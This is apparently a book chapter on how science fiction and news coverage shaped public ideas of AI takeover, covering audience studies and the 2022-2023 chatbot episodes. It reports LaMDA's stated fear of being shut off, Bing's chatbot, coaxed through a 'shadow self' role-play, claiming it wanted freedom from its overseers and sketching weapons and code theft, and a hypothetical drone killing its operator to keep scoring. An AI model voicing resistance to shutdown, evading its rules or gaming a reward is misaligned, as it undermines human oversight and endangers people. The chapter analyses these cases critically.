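Very few researchers have shown people a full-length film and measured their opinions afterwards. Appel, Krause and colleagues did this in *Meaning Through Fiction* with 56 students, most of them women in their early twenties. They randomly assigned some students to watch *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. The others watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a comedy without robots from the same year, about a man who claims to be building a time machine. All the students then answered questions about humanlike robots that care for old people.

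Those who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots might do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was almost as large two weeks later. But they were not significantly more willing to use a robot themselves or get one for a relative. That gap was only 0.16 of a point, which could easily be chance in so small a group.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless found an indirect route from the film to acceptance:

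1. Watching the robot film raised the clarity of students' ideas about such robots by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with a rise of 0.38 in how well the robots fitted a student's own principles and self-image.
3. Each extra point of fit went with a rise of 0.79 in willingness to use one.

Multiplying the three numbers gives an indirect gain of 0.30 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. That is larger than the overall gap of 0.16, so some other reaction to the film may have had the opposite effect. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a robot can also put people off. The students were randomly assigned to a film but not to a level of clarity, so only the first step is firmly causal. People who already liked robots may have found them easier to picture.

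The experiment shows that a single film can teach people what a technology might be for, and that they remember it for at least two weeks. It can't show how *The Terminator* affects audiences. Appel and colleagues concede that a story in which machines are the dangerous result of human arrogance might well have led to less favorable responses to robots. If a takeover film works similarly, its viewers would come away with a clearer idea of an uprising, and might or might not be more afraid of one.

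Experiments with other dark fiction also suggest that its effects are hard to guess. In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) report three experiments on dystopian stories, which are set in oppressive or ruined future societies. The stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violent action. Contrary to conventional wisdom, Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories made people trust politics less or feel less able to change anything.

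Fiction about bad futures can change political attitudes, and researchers who looked only for a loss of trust would have missed this effect. The result may not carry over to films about machines, where the villain is usually a computer rather than a government. But most studies of AI films measure whether people fear or support AI, and few examine what people think it would be right to do about AI.

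### The imagination gap

Lilla Vicsek and Robert Pinter, researchers at Corvinus University of Budapest, thought that asking about fear missed something, because a person might dismiss *The Terminator* as nonsense and still be unable to picture a future with AI that didn't look like it. For *Envisioning AI futures* (2026), they interviewed 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or engineering or worked in computing. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025.

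Vicsek and Pinter first asked the students to describe a very bad future and a good one involving AI and robots, without considering how likely either was. In another part of the interview, they asked what the students actually expected, so they could see whether a student who told a vivid story about a robot war also expected one.

The students imagined bad futures easily, usually by drawing on films. Many thought first of *The Terminator*, and others named *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. One described a civil war between humans and robots in which "everything is in flames", and added that it was probably from some film whose title he didn't know. About a third used a title as shorthand for a whole scenario and expected the interviewer to understand, including one who answered "Like the Matrix!" when asked to imagine a distant negative future.

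The students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for cures, better schools and safer countries, but most mentioned these only briefly. Those who went into detail usually described machines that wash the dishes, cook and clean, or a house that obeys spoken commands. Unlike the bad futures, which transformed the whole of society, the good ones were much like Budapest at the time, except that people had less housework. Only a few students could name a hopeful film, and their examples included *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his computer's operating system and loses it in the end.

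Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". More than half of the students noticed it themselves and said the negative future was easier to talk about. A smaller group said the positive one was easier, though some of them explained that they wanted to be optimistic, which doesn't mean it was easier for them.

Some students who had never watched the films knew the plots from friends or from jokes on the internet. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one student said. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction, yet 50 referred to it without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them at all, though seven of those eight had brought it up on their own. Surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, including the one by Brewer and colleagues, have a problem because people who don't watch takeover films may know the story almost as well as those who do.

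Few of the students took films as forecasts, however. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. Students usually thought that films start from a real problem and exaggerate it, partly because a story needs conflict. They thought the extreme scenarios unlikely and tended to place them 100 or 200 years away. They found a future of helpful household robots more believable. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect.

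Vicsek and Pinter raise another possibility, which they did not measure. If people think of AI takeover as a film plot, they may dismiss a serious warning because it sounds like fiction. In that case films would make people worry too little about losing control of AI, which is the reverse of the usual complaint.

By the second round of interviews, many students had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they relied less on films. They talked more about false information, lost jobs and unfair decisions by computers. In the first round, students had often assumed that AI would never make real art, or not for a very long time. Three years later hardly anyone assumed this, and some worried that it was already happening. Using the programs reassured some students, who felt that films had exaggerated, but others wondered what would follow if a machine could already talk so fluently. Many still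 found it hard to imagine the future, even with a chatbot as a starting point.

The two rounds involved different students, and 30 is a small number, so the change might be partly due to who took part. But ChatGPT probably made some difference, since several students said that their own views had shifted. It is less clear that films are responsible for the gap itself. One student said that the negative version had more potential for drama. That could explain both why film-makers prefer disasters and why students describe them better, in which case happier films might not help much. Vicsek and Pinter could have checked by asking the same students about the future of something that films mostly ignore, such as dentistry. If the good futures were just as vague there, films would not be to blame.

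Vicsek and Pinter think people need better material for imagining good futures. They recommend "backcasting", in which a group agrees on a future it would like and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there. They also mention the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that has run writing contests in which entrants describe a plausible and happy world in 2045. A few of the students had asked for something similar, and one said that without positive utopias people would just keep adapting to whatever technology came next.

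### Japan's friendly robots

If films shape how people feel about AI, people in countries with different stories should feel differently about it. Japan is the usual example. Its best-known robots include Doraemon, a cat, and Astro Boy, a cuddly hero who fights for peace, and many writers say the Japanese have a special affinity for robots.

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2024) compared Japan with France, India and the United States. The polling company YouGov surveyed just over 500 people in each country in December 2022 and January 2023. Respondents read about four kinds of story involving AI and war: smarter weapons making a country stronger, a malevolent AI overthrowing its creators, what it means to be human, and machines as companions. They said which stories they knew and which had influenced their thinking most.

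People in all four countries knew most of these stories, and some in each country connected the uprising with *The Terminator*. The story about stronger weapons had the most influence in every country. The uprising came second in France, India and the United States, but it had little influence in Japan, where 34 percent said that none of the four stories had affected them, compared with 9 percent in India. So far, the results fit the idea that Japan's own robot stories have limited the influence of *The Terminator* there.

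But most of the Japanese respondents who commented in their own words were negative about AI weapons, and many wanted regulation. Bode and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 Ipsos poll, in which 59 percent of Japanese respondents opposed autonomous weapons. In the United States, which produced the Terminator films, 55 percent did.

India fits the theory just as poorly. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works of popular culture, mostly films such as *Robot*, *2.0* and *Ra.One*, and Bode and colleagues note that these contain uprisings much like those in English-language films. Yet the Indians, who named the most films about rebellious robots, were also the most hopeful about AI in war, and some thought it would protect their army. India was the only country in the Ipsos poll where a majority, 56 percent, supported autonomous weapons, which the country with the friendly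 robots strongly opposed.

Japan's constitution renounces war, which gives the Japanese a reason to oppose such weapons that has nothing to do with robots. Several respondents wrote simply that they were against war. A person can be fond of Doraemon and still object to armed robots. The survey therefore can't rule out that friendly stories make the Japanese more comfortable with robots at home or in hospitals, but it does show that any such comfort doesn't extend to the battlefield.

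The answers about influence also need some caution, because respondents had the difficult task of judging for themselves which story had affected them. Asked whether popular culture had influenced their views on regulating AI weapons, 57 percent of Indians and 51 percent of Americans said yes, while 51 percent of the Japanese were unsure. In the next question, many respondents in every country couldn't explain how it had influenced them. Some of the differences between countries may also reflect survey habits, since other researchers have found that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers.

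Many respondents, especially in the United States, worried that people would misuse AI weapons or that the weapons would malfunction, a worry that was not on the list of four stories. Neither fear requires a machine that deliberately turns against its makers, since a misused weapon still does what its user intends and a faulty one harms people by accident. Bode and colleagues suggest that the image of the Terminator may be less influential than most writers assume.

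## How chatbots brought the takeover story back, June 2022 to late 2023

YouGov began surveying people in four countries about AI and war for Bode and colleagues a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. Most of those people knew of machine uprisings only from fiction. Within a year, the *New York Times* had printed a chatbot's claim that it wanted to be free, and the heads of leading AI companies had signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction. The table lists the main events and the films that journalists or officials mentioned in connection with them.

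| Date | Event | Films mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | A Google engineer says that the chatbot LaMDA is sentient | *2001*, *Blade Runner* |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | *The Terminator* |
| February 2023 | The *New York Times* publishes a conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot | *2001* |
| March 2023 | An open letter asks for a six-month pause in AI training | *The Terminator*, in a later column |
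| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google | *The Terminator* |
| 30 May 2023 | Company heads and scientists sign a statement on extinction | *WALL-E* |
| June 2023 | *TIME* runs the cover "The End of Humanity" | None on the cover |
| June 2023 | A US Air Force colonel withdraws a story about a drone killing its operator | *The Terminator* |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI | *Mission: Impossible* |

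### LaMDA's "fear of being turned off"

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test whether it used discriminatory language. LaMDA was Google's system for building chatbots from a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more text. During a conversation about religion, Lemoine noticed that LaMDA was writing about its rights and came to believe it was sentient, or able to feel. Google executives looked into the claim and dismissed it. The company then put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, and he told his story to the *Washington Post*, which published it on 11 June 2022.

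He also published a transcript, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), and one exchange from it spread widely. Lemoine asked what LaMDA was afraid of, and it replied that it had "a very deep fear of being turned off", which "would be exactly like death for me".

Some journalists immediately compared LaMDA to HAL. The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022), which reprinted a *Guardian* article, called the exchange "eerily reminiscent" of *2001*. DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI* (2022) also drew the comparison, and added *Blade Runner* and the series *Westworld*. But LaMDA only wrote about being disconnected, whereas HAL kills four people to prevent it. Lemoine did not think LaMDA was dangerous either, and called it "a sweet kid" in a farewell message to 200 colleagues. He also invited a lawyer to represent it, much as the android Data has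 a lawyer in *Star Trek*.

The original report, *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), mentioned neither HAL nor Skynet. It quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who said that machines could now generate words mindlessly but "we haven't learned how to stop imagining a mind behind them". Most outlets took the same view. Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022) said that people have always attributed human traits to machines, and CNN's *No, Google's AI is not sentient* (Metz, 2022) rejected Lemoine's claim in its title. Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. Google had fired him by the end of July. According to *Google’s AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022), he was by then also complaining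 that the chatbot was racist and biased, which was closer to what he had originally set out to test.

The transcript gives good reasons for doubt. Lemoine edited several sessions together and reworded some of his own questions, though not the answers. Near the start he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It answered "Absolutely". Later it said it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, though it had no family.

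When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no and called itself "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated it like a person, so LaMDA thought she wanted a robot. If he was right that LaMDA gave people the answers they seemed to want, his own transcript proves very little, because he had treated it as a person from the start.

### ChatGPT's first weeks

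OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free test version. According to OpenAI (2022), people first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Others then ranked alternative answers from the program, and the company used the rankings to train it further.

ChatGPT did not make the claims about itself that LaMDA had made. When asked what it was, it began, "I am not a person, but a computer program", as Fortune (2022) reported. It also declined to state opinions or beliefs. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* suggested that OpenAI might have learned from the Lemoine affair.

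Early reports mostly presented ChatGPT as fun, and as trouble for schools and offices. Axios' *New AI chatbot is scary good* (2022) described users who had it rewrite classics or write performance reviews of their colleagues, and raised the question of how teachers and bosses would know who had done the work. Roose's *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (2022), in the *New York Times*, included a joke about "sucking up to our new robot overlords", then turned to homework, computer code and a biblical verse about getting a peanut butter sandwich out of a video recorder. More than a million people had signed up in five days. Roose pointed out that the technology was not really new, since OpenAI had released an earlier version, GPT-3, in 2020, but now anybody could use a powerful model for free on a web page.

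Takeover came up in this coverage within days, but not often. Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, called the program "scary good" and warned that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. On 8 December, *A Smarter Robot* (Lopez, 2022), an edition of the *New York Times*'s morning newsletter, described a story ChatGPT had written about an AI called Assistant. Assistant starts out answering questions and ends up leading a new world order of "peace and prosperity", which is roughly what Colossus promises in the 1970 film.

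Lopez then discussed the danger seriously, citing a survey in which nearly half of the machine-learning researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. Lopez also retold a thought experiment in which a program has to estimate a number, works out that more computing power would help, and destroys humanity to free up the computers people are using. Lopez conceded in the newsletter that this might sound like science fiction, but didn't name a film.

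ChatGPT described human beings as "inferior, selfish and destructive creatures" who "deserve to be wiped out". The website InsideHook called this a "Skynet-worthy answer" and added that OpenAI's content policy had flagged it.

### Bing's "Sydney"

In February 2023 Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, added a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing, and let a limited group of testers use it. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, talked to it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. His column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), appeared two days later with a transcript headlined "I Want to Be Alive". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later called the column one of the most-read stories in the newspaper's history, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

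The transcript shows how Roose and the chatbot got to that line:

1. Roose asked how it felt about its rules. It replied that it felt good about them and did not want to change any.
2. He explained the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that hides dark desires, and asked what the chatbot's was like. It answered that it was "just a chat mode" and might not have one.
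3. He suggested that such a self might wish to change its rules, and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible".
4. It agreed to try, but warned that "this is not the real me" and that it was only an experiment. It then wrote that it was tired of the Bing team controlling it, and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

The headline left out Roose's warning to readers that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone, that it was not sentient, and that it could talk about hacking computers but not do it. But he also wrote that in a science fiction film an engineer would now run in and pull the plug, and that he had trouble sleeping after the conversation.

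When Roose asked for the shadow self's ultimate fantasy, the chatbot began to describe making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, but a safety filter deleted the message. Later it told him that its name was Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project. It also said that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

Other testers had strange conversations with the chatbot. It compared Matt O'Brien, an Associated Press reporter, to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. It also insisted to some users that the year was still 2022. Fortune (2023) noted that people were calling it "unhinged" that week.

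HAL came up again, mostly in commentary. OnlySky wrote that HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors was "beginning to seem quaint by comparison". Tom's Guide's *Bing ChatGPT goes off the deep end* put a picture of HAL above its suggestion that Microsoft should pause the chatbot. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a report from the public radio network NPR, didn't mention a film. It treated the episode as a failure by a company that had hurried to beat its rivals and tested its product too little.

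Microsoft limited how many questions users could ask Bing in a row, to make the chatbot less alarming. Bing now replied to many questions with "I'm sorry but I prefer not to continue this conversation," which sounded rather like HAL's refusals.

### How a language model comes to write that it wants to be free

A large language model estimates which words, or pieces of words, are likely to come next in a text, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Suppose the text so far is "The robot looked up at the engineer and said, 'I want to be". In the stories people have written, "free" is a much more likely next word than "tall".

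A chatbot works in the same way, but the text it continues is a conversation. The conversation begins with instructions from the company, which the user can't see, and includes everything the user and the program have written so far. Further training, such as OpenAI's use of rankings, makes some kinds of answer more likely. Bing's instructions were to be positive and not to reveal the name Sydney, but they were only part of the text that influenced the next word.

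In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) compares this to improvised comedy, in which actors accept whatever their partner makes up and add to it. To show how a conversation can override an instruction, he told ChatGPT never to write the phrase "two bits", and it replied that it wouldn't. He then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of an old musical joke, and ChatGPT immediately answered "two bits".

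Roose did something similar, intentionally or not. He proposed a scene in which a chatbot has a hidden dark side, and the program continued it. Writers had been writing dialogue for such machines since Čapek's robots, and the internet contains a great deal of it, along with reviews of the films and arguments about them. Roose thought the declarations of love might have come from novels in which an AI seduces a human, but he couldn't check because outsiders didn't know exactly what text the companies had used for training.

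One answer in the transcript is fairly strong evidence that the chatbot was drawing on fiction. Roose suggested that Microsoft's staff might be afraid it would become too powerful and betray them. The chatbot agreed, saying they had "seen what happened to other AI systems that became too powerful", which they could have seen only in films and books.

People seldom say "I want to be free" unless they mean it, so we usually take the words as evidence of a wish. They were not such evidence when Bing said them, because they were a likely continuation of the scene whether or not the program wanted anything.

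The rest of the conversation shows that the chatbot's statements about itself were unreliable, and the same process produced its account of wanting freedom. When Roose asked about the people who had built it, it named Alice, Bob and Carol. It said Alice had once baked a cake with salt instead of sugar and had shown it a picture, though it had told him earlier that it couldn't see pictures. When he remarked that the companies' websites did not list these people, it replied that the names were false.

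ChatGPT's denials are no better evidence, because OpenAI trained it to answer that way. To find out whether a program has anything like a wish, researchers would need to study what it does in many situations, including some where nobody has suggested an answer, or examine what happens inside it. Lemoine had told LaMDA that nobody knew how to find feelings among the billions of numbers in its network.

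A chatbot that has no desires can still do harm. Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* was about machines that pursue goals without any feelings about them. A program that continues a story about escaping might also act it out if somebody has connected it to email or a bank account. Bing's chatbot had no such connections, and Roose worried more that it might persuade some people to do something destructive.

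### The pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement

The next warnings came from people who built AI or had studied it for years. In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute also asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". More than a thousand people signed the letter, including Musk.

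*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich's (2023) survey of the British press, says the *Financial Times* presented the letter soberly, as a request from "eminent individuals" for a moratorium. Two weeks later the newspaper published an essay by the investor Ian Hogarth on the race to build "God-like AI", which portrayed AI as a deity rather than a rebellious robot. Hogarth reported that it was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website that day.

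In early May, news broke that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI that might become cleverer than people. Hinton had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the method behind chatbots, and newspapers called him the "godfather of AI". One of the headlines collected in Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* warned that AI could kill humans and "there might be no way to stop it".

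A week later *The Independent* ran an opinion column, *The killer robots are coming!* (Dorrell, 2023), that framed Hinton's warning in terms of the Terminator films. It began with the T-1000, the killer that Skynet sends back in time in *Terminator 2*, and summed up the films as a story in which computers become conscious and then "come for us". Hinton's warning, as Dorrell reported it, was about intelligence and lost jobs, and did not depend on consciousness.

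Dorrell was also a director of the polling company Public First, and was annoyed that the public was so calm. In a Public First survey the month before, 46 percent of British respondents had chosen "curious" to describe their feelings about AI and only 17 percent "scared". By then, ChatGPT had been in the news for months and the pause letter for a few weeks.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the pause letter, it didn't call for a halt to any work, which probably made it easier for them to sign.

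The sentence did not explain how AI might cause extinction, so reporters had to look elsewhere. BBC News listed four dangers that the Center had described, and Nerlich reproduces the list. People might use AI to make chemical weapons, false information might make it harder for societies to decide anything, and a few people might use AI to watch and censor everyone else. The fourth danger was that people would come to depend on machines, as in the film *WALL-E* (2008), in which robots look after people who have grown too idle to walk. None of the four was a robot revolt. The fourth closely resembled Samuel Butler's warning in *Erewhon* (1872).

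Martin Rees had also warned about AI, but he disagreed with the statement's emphasis. Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre whose launch in 2012 had prompted so many Terminator pictures, wrote in *The Independent* on 4 June that AI was a threat on the scale of a pandemic but would not bring the death of humanity. A few days later, many British newspapers reported that an adviser to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had said AI could be powerful enough to kill many people within two years. Nerlich describes a cartoon from those weeks in which a woman reads the headline "AI could destroy humanity" and her husband replies, "Doing our job already".

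*TIME*'s June cover read "THE END OF HUMANITY", with the A and I in "humanity" highlighted. It conveyed the idea of a takeover without showing a robot, but other outlets still used robots. A Freethink article arguing that the press was too credulous about such warnings quotes the headline "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!"

### Why chatbots revived the story

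A chatbot wrote "I" and answered questions about itself, as HAL does. Deep Blue played chess but did not talk, so a journalist who wanted to compare it with HAL had to imagine a personality for it.

In 1966 the sociologist Robert Lee doubted that contact with computers would still reassure people once programs could hold a conversation. Roose's experience fits that doubt, since Bing frightened him even though he had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots, understood roughly how they worked and had rolled his eyes at Lemoine. But he is only one person, and the British public seems to have been mostly curious.

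LaMDA brought the story back only briefly. Its answers were as fluent as Bing's, but the public could not try it, and most coverage soon settled on the view that Lemoine had fooled himself. When ChatGPT came out, readers could test it at home and share what they found. Journalists had once needed an accident, a scientist's warning or a new film to prompt a story, but now they could ask a chatbot at any time for its plans to rule the world and print the reply. Most readers already knew the story. "Everyone has grown up watching sci-fi about AI taking over the world," Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, told Freethink.

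The companies' public stance had changed too. IBM had tried to keep its name away from HAL and to make Deep Blue seem harmless. In 2023 the heads of three AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside nuclear war. Newspapers could now report the possibility of extinction as the opinion of the people building the technology, and no longer needed Skynet to make the idea interesting.

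Business competition also contributed. Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage of ChatGPT grew substantially only in January and February 2023, around the time Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots. Much of that coverage was about companies and products.

All of this happened within a year, so nobody can say exactly how much each cause contributed. The order of events suggests that the signatures mattered a great deal, because *TIME* put the end of humanity on its cover only after ChatGPT had been public for six months and Bing's remarks for more than three.

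### The drone that never killed its operator

In late May 2023 the Royal Aeronautical Society held a conference in London on the future of air combat. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, described a simulation in which a drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missiles. The drone scored points for each missile site it destroyed, but a human operator made the final decision and sometimes refused permission. Verdict quotes Hamilton as saying that the drone "killed the operator" in response to these refusals.

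Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes the next part of his account, in which the trainers took away points for killing the operator and the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator used to give it orders.

Nobody died even in this version, since the operator was simulated too. But the plot was HAL's, in which a machine kills the person standing between it and its mission, and the story came from an officer who ought to know. The Society's summary of the conference put the story under the heading "Is Skynet here already?", as Fear of Landing's *Be Nice to Your Drone* points out. Newspapers had added the killer robots themselves when they reported on the Asilomar meeting in 2009, but this time the organizers made the film comparison first. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* told the story as fact and called it the Air Force's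 "own Terminator movie moment", and The War Zone reported that the drone "went full Terminator".

Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke". There had been no simulation, only a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way. Some outlets corrected the story prominently. PC Gamer changed its headline to *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, and The War Zone added the correction to its article.

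In the same correction, Hamilton said the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize that the outcome was plausible. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a program earns points only for destroying targets, it earns fewer when someone forbids an attack. A gap in the scoring rule had also led Facebook's negotiating programs to turn their English into gibberish in 2017.

But a drone could learn to kill its operator in a simulation only if the programmers had made the operator something it could attack, and had let it practise. The thought experiment doesn't explain why they would do that. It illustrates one way training could go wrong, but many of the first reports presented it as something that had happened.

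### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

A new *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is an AI called the Entity, opened in July 2023, when chatbots were in the news and Hollywood's writers and actors were on strike partly over AI. NPR's film critic Bob Mondello placed it in a line running from HAL through *Colossus*, *WarGames* and Skynet. In Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'*, he remarked that Hollywood had not thought of the things AI was actually doing, such as making undergraduate writing courses impossible to teach, and that none of them was "terribly cinematic".

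President Joe Biden watched the film at Camp David, where Ronald Reagan had watched *WarGames* 40 years earlier. The Associated Press reported this on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed an executive order on AI. In the film's opening minutes, the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with Biden, told the agency that if the president was not already concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

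The evidence that a film affected policy is weaker here than for Reagan and *WarGames*, since Reed did not name any decision that Biden made because of *Mission: Impossible*. The White House had already met the heads of AI companies in May, and in July, the month the film opened, seven companies promised the White House to test their systems for safety. According to the Associated Press, Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and heard how a program could imitate a person's voice from a three-second recording.

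His order required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share the results of their safety tests with the government. It also dealt with faked content, privacy, discrimination and jobs, which have little to do with the Entity.

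## What studies of news coverage found after ChatGPT

Several research groups ran content analyses of the news around ChatGPT's release, coding many texts by fixed rules and counting what they contained. They found that worry about AI increased in the news, though much of it was about fraud, jobs and false information. Takeover seems to have been a small part of the coverage, even though *TIME* put the end of humanity on its cover in June 2023. But coverage of AI grew so much that readers probably came across the idea of takeover far more often than before.

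Few of these researchers counted takeover as a separate topic, so most of the evidence about its share of news coverage comes from broader categories such as "danger" or "long-term risk".

### What changed in 49,000 sentences

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites. Eight of the sites are American, five British and five Indian, and they include the BBC, the *Daily Mail*, Fox News and *The Times of India*. Sites that require a subscription, such as the *New York Times*, are missing. The collection covers the six months on either side of ChatGPT's release and contains 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

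That is too many sentences to code by hand, so Ryazanov and colleagues had a program label them using frame semantics. In this approach to meaning, a frame is a type of situation that a word brings to mind, with a role for each person or thing involved. These frames are much smaller than the news frames Entman described, and one sentence usually contains several.

One of their examples is the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The program labels it like this:

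- "warning" brings up the frame *Warning*
- "artists" fills the role of *Speaker*
- "against using AI-generated images?" fills the role of *Topic*

Ryazanov and colleagues then compared how often each frame occurred before and after the release. The table shows the main changes, including some percentages calculated from their counts.

| | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
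| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger-related frames, as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| *Warning* | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| *Statement* (somebody says something) | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| *Leadership* (chief executives, presidents and so on) | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The study's summary says media attention rose tenfold, but the monthly averages in the table rose a little more than sixfold. Even that could be slightly too high, because the articles came from Google searches, which may favour recent pages. However, *An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) used a different database and found similar growth. Over the same twelve months, ten newspapers from the United States, Britain, Spain, France and Germany ran 273 headlines about AI before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 after it, about five times as many.

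Ryazanov and colleagues conclude from the increase in *Statement* and *Leadership* that experts, company heads and political leaders played a larger part in the news than before. This is plausible, but they did not code who was speaking. Some of the increase in *Statement* also comes from coverage of the chatbots, since reporters had begun to write that "the AI said" something.

The evidence on danger is better, because two people also read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after. One reader judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other reader's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. In the remaining sentences, AI was helping against some danger, or its role was neutral or unclear. Ryazanov and colleagues describe the new tone as more cautious and even alarmist.

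Not much of this has to be about takeover. The *Warning* frame's share tripled, but the study's example of a warning is about artists and pictures. Judging by what the sentences said, much of the shift came from specific misuses, such as more convincing email fraud and cheating in school exams. Broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent of the danger-related sentences according to one reader and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other. Many sentences about takeover would presumably belong in this group, but so would any sentence that mentions "the risks of AI" without specifying them.

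Ryazanov and colleagues say their method can't establish cause. They split the year at ChatGPT's release, but the second half also included GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google. The first half was unusual too, because new image generators were in the news that summer.

### Two months' delay

Columbia Journalism Review found that online coverage began to rise sharply only about two months after ChatGPT's release. In the ten newspapers Sanguinetti and Palomo studied, the number of headlines about AI rose every month, from 44 in November to 446 in May. Rival products, the pause letter and scientists' warnings probably sustained the growth, since the release alone would likely have produced a peak in December and then a decline.

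Columbia University's Tow Center, which collected the figures on online coverage, also studied American television. Business channels mentioned ChatGPT more than cable news channels did, and CNBC mentioned it most. CNN and Fox News reported on what it might do to education and jobs, and one Fox host called it a "woke superweapon". Within six months chatbots were getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrencies had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked. These figures measure how much attention ChatGPT received, not how often anyone said it might take over. A channel for investors has reasons to cover Microsoft and Google that are unrelated to fears of an AI takeover.

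### Headlines

The most pessimistic findings come from a study of headlines. In *‘What they’re not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) sorted 671 British headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme. The largest group, at 37 percent, was "impending danger". Another 26 percent explained what AI was or announced a new product, 13 percent were about something useful it could do, and 11 percent were about its mistakes and misuse. The rest were mostly jokes, reporters' own experiments and headlines that fitted no theme.

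"Impending danger" is a wide category. One headline in it, from the *Daily Mail*, began "Rise of the bots!" and was about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk. Another was about Elon Musk's plan to launch a rival chatbot after warning of "annihilation", and a third was about the head of OpenAI telling American senators that AI could do "significant harm". Only the second is clearly about the end of humanity. The first uses the language of a robot revolt for an article about employment, which suggests that the takeover story influenced the wording of headlines even when the article was about something else.

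Roe and Perkins expected the newspapers' politics to make a difference but found little sign of it. The popular papers did not stand out as a group either. The *Daily Star* had the highest share of danger headlines, at 50 percent, but *The Times* was close behind with 47 percent, and the *Daily Mail* had only 29 percent. The percentages for the two tabloids are based on only about 30 or 40 headlines each.

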